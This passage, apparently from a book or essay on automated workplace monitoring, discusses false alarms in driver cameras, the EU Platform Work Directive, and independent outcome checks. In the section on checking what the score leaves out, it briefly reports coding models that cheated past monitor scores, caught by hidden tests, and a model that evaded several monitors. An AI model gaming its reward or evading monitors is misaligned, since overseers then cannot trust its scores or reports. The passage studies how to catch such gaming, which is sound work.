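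Unlike review, explanations have the drawback that they can make false alarms easier to predict. A driver who learns that a turned head set off the camera knows what to avoid, and a colleague who wants to hide a phone can use the same information. An explanation that describes the evidence of the hazard, such as a phone visible in the clip, reveals less about the trigger. Some of the trucking managers described earlier used an informal version of the same remedy when they discussed clips with drivers and admitted when a warning was wrong.

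European law now gives some workers these rights. Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, that use automated systems to organise people's work. Its rules on those systems protect self-employed workers as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation of other decisions that an automated system makes or supports, and then request a review. The platform must answer that request in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

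The directive therefore requires human judgement before a suspension, but a smaller penalty, such as a lost bonus, can take effect before anyone reviews it. Requiring a human decision also does not guarantee a careful one. The directive applies to digital labour platforms, not to ordinary employers that put cameras in their vans or universities that run essays through a detector, so many of the people in the earlier examples would have no rights under it.

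Research on such rights measures workers' feelings more than their behaviour. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 39 studies of software that manages workers. Explaining how the software makes decisions can help maintain trust and job satisfaction, but involving workers in its design and use appears to help more. Involvement could also reduce false alarms, since drivers could tell the designers that mirror checks set off the camera. But a driver who trusts the system may still avoid its triggers if a false flag has serious consequences.

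### Checking what the score leaves out

None of these remedies reliably catches a careless driver who has learned to keep still. To do that, a company needs a measure that can't be improved just by avoiding the trigger, such as crashes for drivers or hidden tests for a model that writes code. The newborn unit did this by tracking babies' oxygen levels as well as alarms, and Zhou and Tao's hidden tests exposed cheating that the monitor scores had missed. A separate check leaves false alarms and the problems they cause unchanged, but it can show when a falling alarm count is misleading.

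Crashes are too rare to be a good measure of one driver. If vans crash 10 times per million miles and a driver covers 20,000 miles a year, that driver will average one crash every five years. Even a fleet of 100 such drivers would average only about 20 crashes a year, and a fall to 14 could easily be luck. Crash records are therefore better for deciding whether a large fleet should keep its cameras than for deciding which drivers should get a bonus.

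Hidden tests can run on every program a model writes, but they stop being an independent check if their results are used in the reward. Choosing the model with the best hidden-test score from many trained models also favours those that happen to exploit the tests, though less strongly than training on the tests would. Adding a second monitor is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome, because a model that learns to evade one monitor may also evade others, as in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

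Random checks can catch careless agents before a crash. Suppose the delivery company reviews every flag and also compares one round in 50 with the driver's phone records, with a penalty of 250 for using the phone at the wheel. The check lowers a phone-using driver's average payoff by 5 a round, regardless of head position. Careless driving with a still head now yields −5 and careful driving still yields 0, so the best choice is to put the phone away and check the mirrors normally. Drivers would have to let their employer see when they used their phones, which many might reasonably refuse. The method also works only for hazards that leave a record, which daydreaming does not.
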